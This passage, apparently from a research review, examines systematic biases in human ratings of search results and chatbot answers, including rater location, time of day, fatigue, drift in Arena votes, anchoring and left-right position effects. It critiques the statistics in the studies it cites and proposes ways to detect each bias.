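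Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without overused words such as "delve". The result was inconclusive overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% of choices went to the version without the overused words, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had learned to associate "delve" with AI. They also think that forcing ChatGPT to insert particular words made some abstracts worse.

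Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved the method. They compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one trained on human preferences and one not, to find words that the preference-trained version used more. They had that version write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, then selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many of these words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them from Africa, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing inattentive and very fast participants. Participants preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

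The paper calls this preference highly significant, but the test behind that claim treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. It also fits a mixed-effects model, but tests whether the win rate differs from zero instead of from 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 56%, which is consistent with either a slight preference for the words or no preference.

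Neither experiment tests location. The second had no comparison group in Europe or North America, and the researchers had removed every abstract that contained "delve" or another of the 21 words. If British raters had also chosen the wordier abstracts 52.4% of the time, where the raters lived would be irrelevant. Juzek and Ward make no claim to have settled this, and suggest other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and most of the words were already becoming more popular before chatbots. Hurried raters may also treat impressive words as a sign of quality, wherever they live. (If so, removing the fastest participants would have weakened the effect.)

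A direct test would give the same abstracts to raters of similar age in, say, Nigeria and the UK. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.4-point difference, researchers would need about 6,800 independent ratings from each country. If ratings were as clustered as in the 2025 experiment, they would need about 27,000 from each. Even a clear difference would not prove that the difference shaped ChatGPT, because OpenAI has not published where its raters lived or what they chose.

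### Faults in location data

Many projects infer a rater's country from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowdworkers' judgements of misinformation, used this method and notes that one worker may have several addresses because they use different devices or connect from different places. A virtual private network (VPN) can also make a rater in Nairobi appear to be in London. At best, an IP address shows where a rater is connecting from, which is weak evidence of culture if the rater moved from Kenya to London last year.

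Kirk and colleagues recorded both country of birth and country of residence, and found that some participants' self-reported details on Prolific were outdated or wrong. Lee and colleagues accepted only people who were citizens and residents of a country and had spent most of their lives there. This gives a cleaner comparison between countries but excludes immigrants, who may belong to the target population.

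Recording raters in the wrong country usually makes countries look more alike. If two countries' true average ratings differ by 10 points, and 10% of the raters recorded in each country are actually from the other, the measured gap will be only 8 points.

If a translated answer sounds warm in Portuguese and stiff in Hindi, Brazilians and Indians are not rating the same item, even if professionals translated it. Researchers can separate the effect of language from that of country by showing the same text in two countries that share a language. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024), a dataset of stereotypes, did this by having people in two regions rate its Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali material. Researchers can also measure the effect of translation directly by randomly assigning bilingual raters in one country to either version.

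Running a study in English in every country avoids translation but changes who takes part. D3CODE accepted only people who reported a high level of English, so its Chinese and Brazilian raters were probably more educated and more exposed to foreign media than other people in their countries. The differences between these raters may therefore be smaller than the differences between the countries' populations.

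Pay and working hours can also vary with country. Raters for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If a company's night-shift raters are mostly from the Philippines, adding a daytime team from there would help separate the effects of country and fatigue. The next section describes weekday patterns and a religious festival that affected ratings in some countries but not others.

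## Time of day, fatigue and changing standards

The same person may rate an answer differently at 4 a.m. than after lunch, or more harshly this year than last. Such a shift is a systematic bias when most raters share it. The best evidence on time of day and work sessions comes from search-engine rating, and the best on changes over months comes from votes on chatbots.

### Hours and weekdays at Microsoft Bing

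*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) examined ratings that Microsoft had collected to evaluate its search engine, Bing. Raters saw a search query and a web page, and had to consider the page's topic, authority and recency in judging it bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect. The researchers scored these labels 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. They looked for patterns in several hundred thousand ratings from routine work, in about 20 combinations of language and region, rather than running an experiment.

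Average scores varied with the rater's local time and were low between 2 and 6 a.m. and high in the morning and early afternoon. Hourly averages ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 points above it, a gap of 6.5 points. Thomas and colleagues suggest mood as one explanation, since other researchers have found that people smile less when they are awake overnight. The study had no record of the raters' moods, and tiredness would fit the pattern equally well.

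Weekday differences were smaller, from 1.02 points below the mean to 1.22 above. Raters generally gave higher scores early in the week, but the pattern varied by country. American raters gave much higher scores at weekends, the increase was smaller among Chinese raters, and Spanish raters gave very low scores on Mondays. A correction based on worldwide weekday averages would raise weekend scores everywhere, so it could increase the bias in the US, where weekend scores were already high.

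These raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a qualifying test. Auditors checked their work, and the raters were paid by the hour, so they gained little by rushing. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers who have less training and more reason to hurry. That is plausible, but the size of the effect could be quite different for chatbot ratings, because scoring a web page against a long rulebook is not much like choosing the more helpful of two replies.

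### Separating the hour from the people working then

Different people work at different times. On Prolific, for example, 30,000 to 40,000 fewer participants were active at weekends than in midweek during 2022, according to *What over 1,000,000 participants tell us about online research protocols*. If night workers are stricter than day workers, night-time scores will be lower even if nobody's judgement changes.

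Suppose strict raters average 60 at every hour and lenient raters average 70. If lenient raters give three-quarters of the daytime ratings and strict raters give three-quarters of the night-time ones, the average falls from 67.5 by day to 62.5 by night. A mixed-effects model with a baseline for each rater would compare each person's night-time scores with their own daytime scores and show no difference. If every rater scored 5 points lower at night, it would show a 5-point drop.

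Thomas and colleagues fitted a model with a baseline for each rater to about 295,000 ratings, and the effect of the hour remained statistically significant, so a change in who was working can't explain all of it. But the figures of 3.79 below and 2.71 above appear to be plain averages, and the researchers published only test statistics for the model. The effect of "almost six points" that they mention refers to the graph of those averages, so the drop within individual raters could be smaller.

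Rater baselines also don't account for differences between web pages. Each rater received pages at random from those available at the time, so if the pages available at night were worse, scores would fall without any change in the raters. Someone working at 4 a.m. because they can't sleep may also rate differently from someone on a planned night shift. Randomly assigning both shifts and pages would deal with these problems.

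Ratings differed more between individual raters than between hours of the day. After Thomas and colleagues adjusted for time of day, the baselines of the middle half of raters still spanned 15 points. These differences largely average out across hundreds of raters, but a night-time drop that most raters share does not.

### A night-time baseline against an afternoon challenger

When engineers at Bing compare two versions of the search engine, the scores usually differ by a few points at most. Suppose the current version's true score is 62 and a new version's is 60. If people rate the current version in the lowest-scoring hour of the night, it will get about 58. If they rate the new version at 2 p.m., when scores run almost 2 points above average, it will get nearly 62. The worse version would then appear to lead by almost 4 points. With 1,000 independent ratings of each version and a standard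 deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for that lead would run from roughly 1.5 to 6 points, so the wrong result would be statistically significant.

This can happen without anyone planning it. A company may rate its current system first and reuse those scores when a new system is ready to compare. A new version of a search engine may also return pages that nobody has rated, so the company collects new ratings for those pages only. A chatbot developer who scores each new model separately and compares it with last month's scores takes the same risk.

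Pairwise comparisons remove the effect of raters becoming harsher overall, but not the effect of changes in what they prefer. If raters prefer shorter answers when they are tired, a short answer that loses a comparison at noon could win the same comparison at midnight.

### Fatigue during a work session

Thomas and colleagues also measured how ratings changed within a session, which they defined as a run of ratings with no break of more than an hour. Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour, which would add more than 4 points over four hours if the rise were steady. Successive scores became more alike, and each rating took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before.

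Practice could explain the speed, but a practised rater should still distinguish good pages from bad ones. Faster, less varied ratings suggest that tired raters assumed pages were adequate instead of checking them. Thomas and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation, though they note that the button layout may have made a good score easier to click.

Scores could also be higher in later hours without anyone's standards changing during a session. Only long sessions have a fourth hour, and people may stop early on days when they feel harsh and carry on when they feel generous. Their model had a baseline for each rater but apparently not for each session, so it could not rule this out.

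How scores changed during a session also depended on the time of day. They rose fastest around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but between about 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. they fell the longer people worked. Subtracting the average rise of 1.09 points per hour from every session would therefore make the night-time ratings, which were already too low, even lower. Thomas and colleagues describe the effect as 23 times higher at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. but don't state the baseline. It can't be the average rise, because that would mean 25 points an hour.

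On Saturdays and Sundays, scores dropped less late at night and early in the morning than on weekdays, but they were lower in the late afternoon and early evening. Since weekends and working hours also differ between countries, a full model would need a separate term for each combination of hour, day of the week and location, or more than 3,000 terms. Thomas and colleagues left choosing the important ones to future work.

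Distraction is harder to link to bias. On Microsoft's wider rating platform, more than half of the workers did more than one kind of task within any twelve-minute window. People who did more kinds of task in a day were slightly less accurate on questions with known answers, by about 0.3% for each extra kind. Thomas and colleagues can't say whether switching caused the errors or whether people switched because they were doing badly. In any case, lower accuracy alone does not tell a researcher in which direction the errors went. (The study also covers anchoring and a preference for the left side of the screen, which the next section discusses.)

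### A sudden drop during a religious festival

In April 2021, a quality score for one part of Bing fell by about 1.5 points almost overnight. Bing calculated this score every day from tens of thousands of ratings, and it normally moved by about 0.1 points from one day to the next. The researchers knew of no change to the search results that could explain the drop, and neither the rating system nor the workload had changed.

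The drop came mainly from raters in a small number of countries. If those countries supplied a fifth of the ratings, scores there would have had to fall by about 7.5 points to lower the overall score by 1.5. When Bing collected another set of ratings, the score returned to normal, which is good evidence that the drop came from a temporary change in the raters rather than a change in the search results.

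The score fell during a major religious festival that many people observed in most of the affected countries. Thomas and colleagues, who don't name the religion, suggest that fasting, ceremonies or broken routines had left some raters tired or hungry. They did not interview the raters and accept that they can't prove this. The timing and geography fit, but it was a single episode, and the researchers looked for an explanation only after seeing the drop. Comparing the same raters' scores during the festival over several years would be a better test.

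By the definitions used here, the shift was a systematic bias, because averaging tens of thousands of ratings a day did not remove it, although Thomas and colleagues call it "just noise". Someone who tested a new search algorithm only on those days could have rejected it because of when the test ran.

### Tests closer to chatbot rating

Few studies seem to have directly tested how the time of day affects ratings of chatbot answers, but studies of text labelling offer some evidence on fatigue. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels from 908 Americans who each checked 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive language.

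The evidence is weaker than the study's significance tests suggest. About 15 people labelled each tweet, and they all saw it at the same position in the batch, so a tweet that happened to be mild lowered the rate at that position about 15 times. The standard errors match a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent. If two labels of the same tweet were correlated at 0.3, the design effect would be about 5 and the true standard errors would be more than twice as large. The result for offensive language would probably still be significant, but the one for hate speech would not.

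If both results are real, tired raters in both groups may have drifted towards the answer that needed the least checking. The tired Bing raters gave higher scores, and the tired tweet raters reported less harm. In safety ratings, this habit would make an AI system look safer than it is. However, Beck and colleagues did not measure fatigue directly, and they note that they could not separate it from other order effects because the order was fixed.

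*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga et al., 2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, and two of them gave increasingly long runs of the same label. These changes suggest fatigue, but speed did not predict agreement. Most of the acceleration came early, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after speed had levelled off.

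Timing predicted agreement much better. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers point to coursework deadlines, which spread the later work over more days. But students who repeatedly labelled tweets within a minute of each other may have been sitting together and discussing their answers. If so, agreement fell partly because they were later judging the tweets independently.

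Researchers who collect ratings of AI writing sometimes check for fatigue. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) logged how long people took to compare each of 60 pairs of stories. Raters' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Removing one especially fast rater, a professional reader, changed the overall win rates by at most 1.9 percentage points. Given the Setswana result, a time log is a useful warning sign, but it can't show whether a rater's standards have shifted.

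People's preferences between chatbot answers vary from day to day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later, with their first choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. This is evidence that preferences are unstable, but it doesn't show that they shift in one direction, since the changes could have cancelled out. An experiment on time of day could use the same method, with half the participants judging first in the morning and the other half first at night.

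The timing of ratings can also favour one kind of writer. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) studied Community Notes, a system in which users of the social network X write and rate notes that add context to posts. Ratings of human-written notes became less positive as the notes got older, while ratings of AI-written notes fell only about half as steeply. Late ratings would therefore favour AI more than early ratings would, even for the same notes.

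When raters talk to a live chatbot, its performance may also vary with the time of day. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attribute about 20% of the variation in its average score to daily and weekly cycles, which may occur because the provider changes how it runs the model when demand is high. The amplitudes they report imply a share closer to 10%, because a wave's variance is half the square of its amplitude. They also tested only one problem. Still, researchers studying rater fatigue should show raters saved answers, so that changes in the chatbot aren't mistaken for fatigue.

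### The rater-state hypothesis

Fatigue is an example of what Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a rater's state, meaning the person's current mood, attention and emotional control. They hypothesise that strained raters favour immediate, unconditional comfort and that training passes this preference on to chatbots. They have proposed a test of this hypothesis but have not shown that it happened to any model.

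Emotional strain could affect ratings in two ways. Workers who label violent or abusive material might still be distressed when they move on to comparing chatbot answers, which would make their preferences depend on earlier assignments. The comparisons themselves might also involve conversations about self-harm, abuse or loss, and a rater's preferences would then drift during a session as distressing conversations accumulate.

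There is good evidence that content moderators have worked under severe strain, but little about people who compare chatbot answers. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one worker said that on days when they were annoyed by how sensitive people are, they might label a borderline tweet as not hateful. Another said they had to leave the computer every half hour or so when labelling hate speech. These accounts support the idea that a rater's state affects ratings, but not the claim about comforting answers.

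Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. Only one is directly about raters, who should prefer unconditional validation more the longer they have been exposed to disturbing content. Testing it requires individual rating histories, which AI companies keep private. The other four are about finished models. A model affected by this preference should be most validating on prompts about trauma or loneliness and close to normal on neutral ones. It should also devote more of its answer to validation before suggesting what to do, and refuse less often when a message could call for either support or a safety response. Models trained with different groups of raters should differ most on emotional prompts.

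Their audit would use 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions, with at least five answers per prompt from each model. Software would measure features such as how early validation appears and the ratio of validation to practical suggestions. They define this ratio as (V + 1)/(R + 1), where V is the number of validating sentences and R is the number of sentences that redirect the user towards advice or help. An answer with four validating sentences and one suggestion would score 2.5.

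A high score on distressing prompts would not show what caused it. A company might have deliberately designed a warm chatbot, or even rested and contented raters might like warmth. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this and intend their first study only to check whether the measurements work. The study would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. GPT-4o, not people, judged the newly generated answer pairs for the preference-training stage, so the comparison can provide little evidence about the state of human raters.

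Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis becomes less likely if preferences stay stable over time once researchers account for topic, model version and changes in instructions, or if individual raters do not drift during sessions. A controlled experiment would be more decisive. A company could randomly assign some raters to distressing work and others to neutral work, then have both groups choose between comforting and practical answers. If strain moved choices by 15 percentage points, as in the paper's illustrative example, about 170 independent choices per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose experiments with induced stress, but warn that these need ethical review because they could harm participants.

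### Rising standards on Arena

Much better data exist on drift over months. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1,260,967 blind votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes on pairs of models with fixed versions, which were either dated releases or models anyone could download. Any change in people's verdicts on such a pair therefore had to come from the voters, their questions, or how the site and the companies ran the models.

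For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in 2023 and at least 50 in February to August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose for every one of these pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

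Voters became harsher, but the site's overall figures don't show this because the models' answers also improved, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Across all models, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, models improved so much that a typical one from the end would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the start.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a vote with a simple model. A voter perceives the answers as having qualities q_A and q_B, and accepts an answer only if it reaches a threshold r. The voter chooses "both are bad" if

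max(q_A, q_B) < r

If answers A and B have qualities of 60 and 50 and the voter's threshold is 55, A wins. If the threshold rises to 65, the voter rates both as bad, although A is still better. Noticing more flaws has the same effect, because it lowers the quality the voter perceives in each answer. An analyst can't tell from the votes whether the threshold rose or the voter looked more closely.

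As this model predicts, voters' preferences between the two answers changed much less than their willingness to accept either. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, and the 95% interval for its total change was −1.9 to 1.9 points. During 2023, however, when there were few votes on a small set of models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points and then partly recovered.

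Even if voters' preferences stay the same, the drift can affect a ranking that counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu do in their ratings. Suppose 64% of votes pick a winner and the stronger model gets two-thirds of them. Counting the rest as half-wins gives it a score of 61%, or a lead of about 75 points. If 14% of all votes then move from picking a winner to "both are bad", its score falls to 58% and its lead to about 58 points. The models look closer together, although voters who pick a winner still choose the stronger one two-thirds of the time.

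### Whether the voters or something else changed

Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared voters with themselves to test whether "both are bad" votes rose because the pool of voters had changed, with early enthusiasts giving way to sceptics. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though with a larger standard error of 0.68. A changing pool cannot explain these results if each recorded voter is one person.

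They then looked only at each voter's first recorded vote. People who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair. These voters had no earlier recorded votes on Arena, so the later ones seem to have arrived with higher standards, perhaps from using other chatbots. But they could also have been fussier people to begin with.

The data identify voters by network address, which weakens both tests. Colleagues who share an office connection may be counted as one voter, so an apparent "within-voter" change could come from different people voting. A regular visitor who switches connections may be counted as a newcomer, so a recorded first vote could come from someone with months of experience. These errors make the two tests less distinct, but they seem unlikely to produce a steady rise across the whole site on their own.

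The researchers also checked explanations that had nothing to do with the voters. These are some of the results:

| Possible explanation | Check | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder or different questions | Adjusted for language, type of question and conversation length | 1.57 |
| Harder or different questions | Only easy English questions with a single reply | 1.30 |
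| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Only trends between one page change and the next | 1.03 |
| A surge of visitors in August 2024 | Final week removed | 1.56 |
| A few very active voters | Most active 1% removed | 1.65 |

The rise remained in every check in the table, but several checks made it smaller, and most addressed only one explanation at a time. If small changes in questions, model settings and the website all contributed, the part due to the voters could be well below 1.71 points. The data also contain no text of questions or answers, so the researchers had to rely on labels for features such as complexity and creativity. In their sensitivity analysis, unrecorded features of the questions could explain the whole trend only if a complete set of features explained about twelve times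 as much of the variation in votes as the recorded ones did, which is a rather extreme assumption.

They attribute the rise to general progress in AI, with older models coming to seem inadequate as people got used to better ones. This would have to happen gradually, since a single encounter with a strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the average quality of models on Arena rose almost in a straight line with time, and any other influence that grew steadily over those months would fit the data just as well. The data also end in August 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, and the study can't show whether standards kept rising at the same rate.

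### Using unchanged models to correct the drift

Researchers can use an unchanged model as a reference item by having people keep rating it. If its ratings fall, the cause must be something other than the model, and researchers can use the size of the fall to adjust the ratings other models received in the same period.

Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes in one model's comparisons rises from 12% in January to 20% in May. If the share for pairs of other models that haven't changed rises by 7 percentage points over the same months, subtracting that increase leaves a rise of 1 point. Without this adjustment, the company might conclude that an update or a server problem had damaged its model.

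Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on 18 models that each had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the results for its own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, but three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

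This also shows that most of the drift was common to the models, so separate faults in 17 of them are an unlikely explanation. The cause could still be harder questions across the site rather than the voters, because either would have affected all the models, and the correction would have removed either effect. Saved pairs of questions and answers would be a stricter reference, since neither part could change.

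The correction is most useful for scores, thumbs-down clicks and other verdicts on whether an answer is good enough. A developer who combines such labels from 2023 and 2024 mixes two standards, and a reward model trained on them may learn to underrate answers from the later batch. A company should remove the drift if it wants to know whether a model has deteriorated, but not if it wants to know whether today's users are satisfied, because their higher expectations are part of what it wants to measure.

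## Anchoring and order effects

A rating can depend on what the rater saw a moment earlier. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) describe a classic experiment in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among people who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among people who saw the same numbers in reverse. The first few numbers acted as an anchor, and both medians were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

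In rating work, the anchor may be the previous item, the first item of the session or a suggestion on the screen. It can shift a rating in either direction. Suppose an answer that would score 60 by itself comes straight after one that scored 90. The rater might give it 65 because the earlier answer pulled the rating up, or 55 because the answer looks worse by contrast.

When items appear in random order, these shifts affect all models alike and mostly add noise. They become a systematic bias when the order is fixed. If raters always see the current model's answer before the new model's, a pull toward the first rating makes the two models look more alike, while a contrast with the first answer exaggerates their difference.

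### Conflicting evidence from search results

In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) varied the quality of the first 20 documents each rater judged for a search topic (high, medium or low), then compared ratings of the next 28. Raters who started with good documents gave lower ratings than raters who started with bad ones. According to Thomas and colleagues, the difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, or a tenth of its range.

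Shokouhi and colleagues mostly found that ratings shifted toward the rating of the preceding document. They used 400 Bing queries with three documents each, and 220 raters labeled documents bad, good or perfect. One group of professional raters judged only the third document, while two other groups judged it immediately after one of the other documents. Compared with the first group, raters chose "good" more often after a "good" document and "perfect" more often after a "perfect" one. After a "bad" document, however, they chose "bad" less often, which is a contrast effect.

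Only the result for "good" is overwhelming. The paper's p-values for "bad" and "perfect" (0.003 and 0.009) match a test with one degree of freedom, but comparing three labels requires two. The correct values are about 0.012 and 0.034.

Raters' habits could also explain part of the pull, because the researchers grouped the results by the label each rater gave the first document. A rater who favors the middle option will tend to call both documents "good", whatever their order. Grouping by a separate panel's label for the first document would avoid this problem.

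### The first label of a session

Thomas and colleagues looked for anchoring in more than 300,000 routine Bing ratings by almost 600 people. For each work session, they compared the first label with the later ones. If the first label was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect" and 13% less likely to be "bad". If it was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". Four of the five labels were more common later in sessions that opened with them, but "fair" was 7% less common.

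These are relative changes. If 5% of labels are normally "perfect", an increase of 47% takes the share to about 7.4%.

Differences in how generously raters label could also produce much of this effect. Suppose half the raters call 2% of pages perfect, the other half call 8% perfect, and no one is influenced by earlier pages. A session that opens with "perfect" probably belongs to a generous rater, so the expected share of later "perfect" labels is 6.8%, which is 36% above the average of 5% even without anchoring.

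The better evidence is how the effect changed during a session. The second label was the most likely to match the first, the third was a little less likely, and so on until the match rate levelled off some time after the tenth. A rater's habits would raise the match rate equally at every position, so they cannot explain the decline. Thomas and colleagues conclude that raters calibrate their scale as they see more pages.

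### What may reconcile the findings

Shokouhi and colleagues suggest that the two experiments measured different things. Twenty documents are enough for a rater to learn what standard to expect for a topic, and the rater then judges later documents against that standard. A single document is too little to set a standard, but it may lead the rater to expect the next one to be similar.

Anchoring and contrast could both affect the same rating. Suppose a rating moves 10% of the way towards the previous document and, once the rater has formed a standard, also moves away from that standard by 20% of the gap. After one document that is 30 points better, the next rating rises by 3 points. After a long run of such documents, it rises by 3 points and falls by 6, for a net contrast effect of 3 points.

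This explanation does not account for the contrast that Shokouhi and colleagues found after a single bad document. Thomas and colleagues offer another explanation, based on work by the psychologists Epley and Gilovich. Raters may start from their previous judgement and adjust it for any difference they notice. If the difference is small or hard to see, they adjust too little and the ratings end up too close together. If it is obvious, they may adjust fully or too far. An irrelevant page is obviously different from a relevant one, but "good" and "perfect" pages are easier to confuse because both are relevant.

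The studies also differed in how they mixed topics. Scholer's raters worked through one topic at length, Shokouhi's saw two documents per query, and the Bing sessions switched between queries. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the quality of the long run and of the last document independently, for instance by ending a run of 20 excellent documents with a terrible one.

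A similar experiment on automated judges found a contrast effect after only four documents. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had language models score batches in which four excellent or four irrelevant documents came before four fairly relevant ones. On most topics, all four models scored the same fairly relevant documents lower after the excellent ones than after the irrelevant ones. With eight documents in each part, three models still did so, but Llama 2 70B showed the opposite pattern. The models are several generations old and received the whole batch at once, so the result is a poor guide to how people rate. It suggests that developers who save money by having an automated judge grade answers in batches should check whether the order affects the scores.

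There is less evidence about votes on chatbots. On Arena, encountering a strong model once did not make a voter's next verdict harsher (see the previous section).

### How to detect an order effect

The first step is to give each rater the items in a separate random order and record it. A researcher can then fit a version of the mixed-effects model:

rating = item + rater + a × previous rating + b × first rating + c × position + error

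A positive value of a means a pull towards the previous rating, and a negative value means a contrast with it. If a is −0.1, an answer that follows a score of 80 will score 2 points lower than it would after a score of 60. The coefficient b measures the same effect for the first rating of the session, and c accounts for any steady drift from fatigue.

A rater's previous score also reflects their mood at the time, which may carry over to the next item and be mistaken for an effect of the previous item, so it is worth repeating the analysis with the average score that *other* raters gave the previous item. Because the order is random, the quality of the previous item is random too, and a relationship between this average and the next rating is evidence of a real order effect.

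The second step is to plot how often each label matches the first one, by position in the session. Anchoring on the first item should produce a high match rate that falls and then levels off. The plot should include only sessions of, say, 20 or more ratings, so that the same sessions contribute to every point. Otherwise the line could fall because people who do short sessions use fewer distinct labels.

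The third step is to compare the real sequences with shuffled ones. Suppose the second label matches the first in 34% of sessions. The researcher shuffles the labels within each session, recalculates the match rate and repeats this 1,000 times. If the shuffled rates average 28% and nearly all fall between 26% and 30%, something about the order adds roughly 6 points to the match rate. Shuffling preserves each rater's habits and each session's mix of labels, so neither can explain the difference.

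Shuffling also corrects for a statistical artefact. If someone gives ten ratings and one is above their average, the other nine must average slightly below that average. Once the researcher subtracts the rater's average, neighbouring ratings will therefore have a correlation of about −0.11 even in a random order, which looks like a contrast effect. With 50 ratings, the correlation is −0.02. The shuffled sequences contain the same artefact, so comparing the original sequences with them removes it.

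### When similar items sit next to each other

These methods don't work if the queue is sorted. Suppose raters find 80% of a strong model's answers acceptable and 40% of a weak model's, and the company sends out each model's answers in separate blocks. The next answer will be rated acceptable 67% of the time after an acceptable answer and 50% of the time after an unacceptable one. To a researcher who didn't know about the blocks, each rating would seem to strongly influence the next, even though every rater judged every answer independently.

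Shuffling the labels would not expose the mistake, because it breaks up both the blocks and any anchoring. The researcher first needs to subtract the average score that other raters gave each answer, then test whether what remains is related to the previous item.

Thomas and colleagues anticipated this objection. They used only ratings from busy periods, when raters were working through results for tens of thousands of queries from several ranking systems in random order. They could not randomise language, since people rate only in languages they read. If Bing's results were worse in one language, ratings in that language would have resembled each other throughout a session, and the match rate would have stayed level rather than falling as it did.

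Shokouhi and colleagues met the same problem when they looked for anchoring among ordinary Bing users. Among people who clicked on two results, leaving both pages within 15 seconds was 46% more common than it would have been if the two visits were unrelated. However, a search that returns one poor page is likely to return others. The researchers therefore compared the second visits with visits to the same pages by people who had not clicked on anything else first, and still found a difference. They acknowledge that this comparison controls for the quality of the pages but not for how patient the visitors were.

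### Left and right

In a pairwise comparison, the two answers usually appear side by side, and some raters favour the one on the left. The swap test measures this bias by showing the same pair in both orders to different raters. If model A wins a share L of comparisons when it is on the left and R when it is on the right, (L + R)/2 estimates how much raters prefer A, and (L − R)/2 estimates how much the side matters.

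Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained raters two copies of a page of search results, one on a white background and the other on a neon green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. The preference for green was 26.5% averaged over the two arrangements, and position moved it by 5.5 points in either direction. With 500 people per arrangement, the 95% interval for the 11-point gap is about 6 to 16 points.

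White won both times, so a company that had tested only one arrangement would still have picked the correct page, though it might not have in a closer contest. In the pairwise model described earlier, the gap corresponds to a γ of about 0.29, which would give the left-hand page 57% of the votes in an otherwise even comparison.

Experienced raters showed a much smaller bias. Thomas and colleagues took about 5,000 pairs of results pages and collected five ratings with each page on the left, more than 50,000 in total. Raters preferred a page about 2% more often when it was on the left. This figure seems to be relative, since the reported test statistic fits a page being chosen roughly 49.5% of the time on the right and 50.5% on the left. They attribute the smaller effect to the raters' experience, but the pages were different too, so the comparison doesn't show that training removes the bias.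 Showing each page equally often on both sides stops the bias from favouring either one.

### Familiar sources

People often come to like something because they have seen it before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Thomas and colleagues counted how many times each Bing rater had already seen pages from a given website, and found that scores rose by 0.5 points on a 100-point scale with each exposure. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the number of exposures was almost unrelated to how long the rater had been working.

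A more worrying alternative explanation is that good websites appear more often. A rater's thirtieth page from one site probably comes from a large, well-known site, while many first exposures come from obscure ones. Thomas and colleagues argue that a site's pages have no reason to improve over time, but this answers the objection only if the model compares each site with itself, and they mention no per-site baseline. The increase also can't continue indefinitely at the same rate, because 100 exposures would add 50 points.

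Chatbot raters might similarly warm to a model whose style they recognise, even if its name is hidden. To test this, a researcher could show the same saved answer to some raters early in a project and to others after they had seen dozens of answers from that model. For comparison, both groups would also see saved answers from a second model that one group had seen as often as the other.

### The order of the questions

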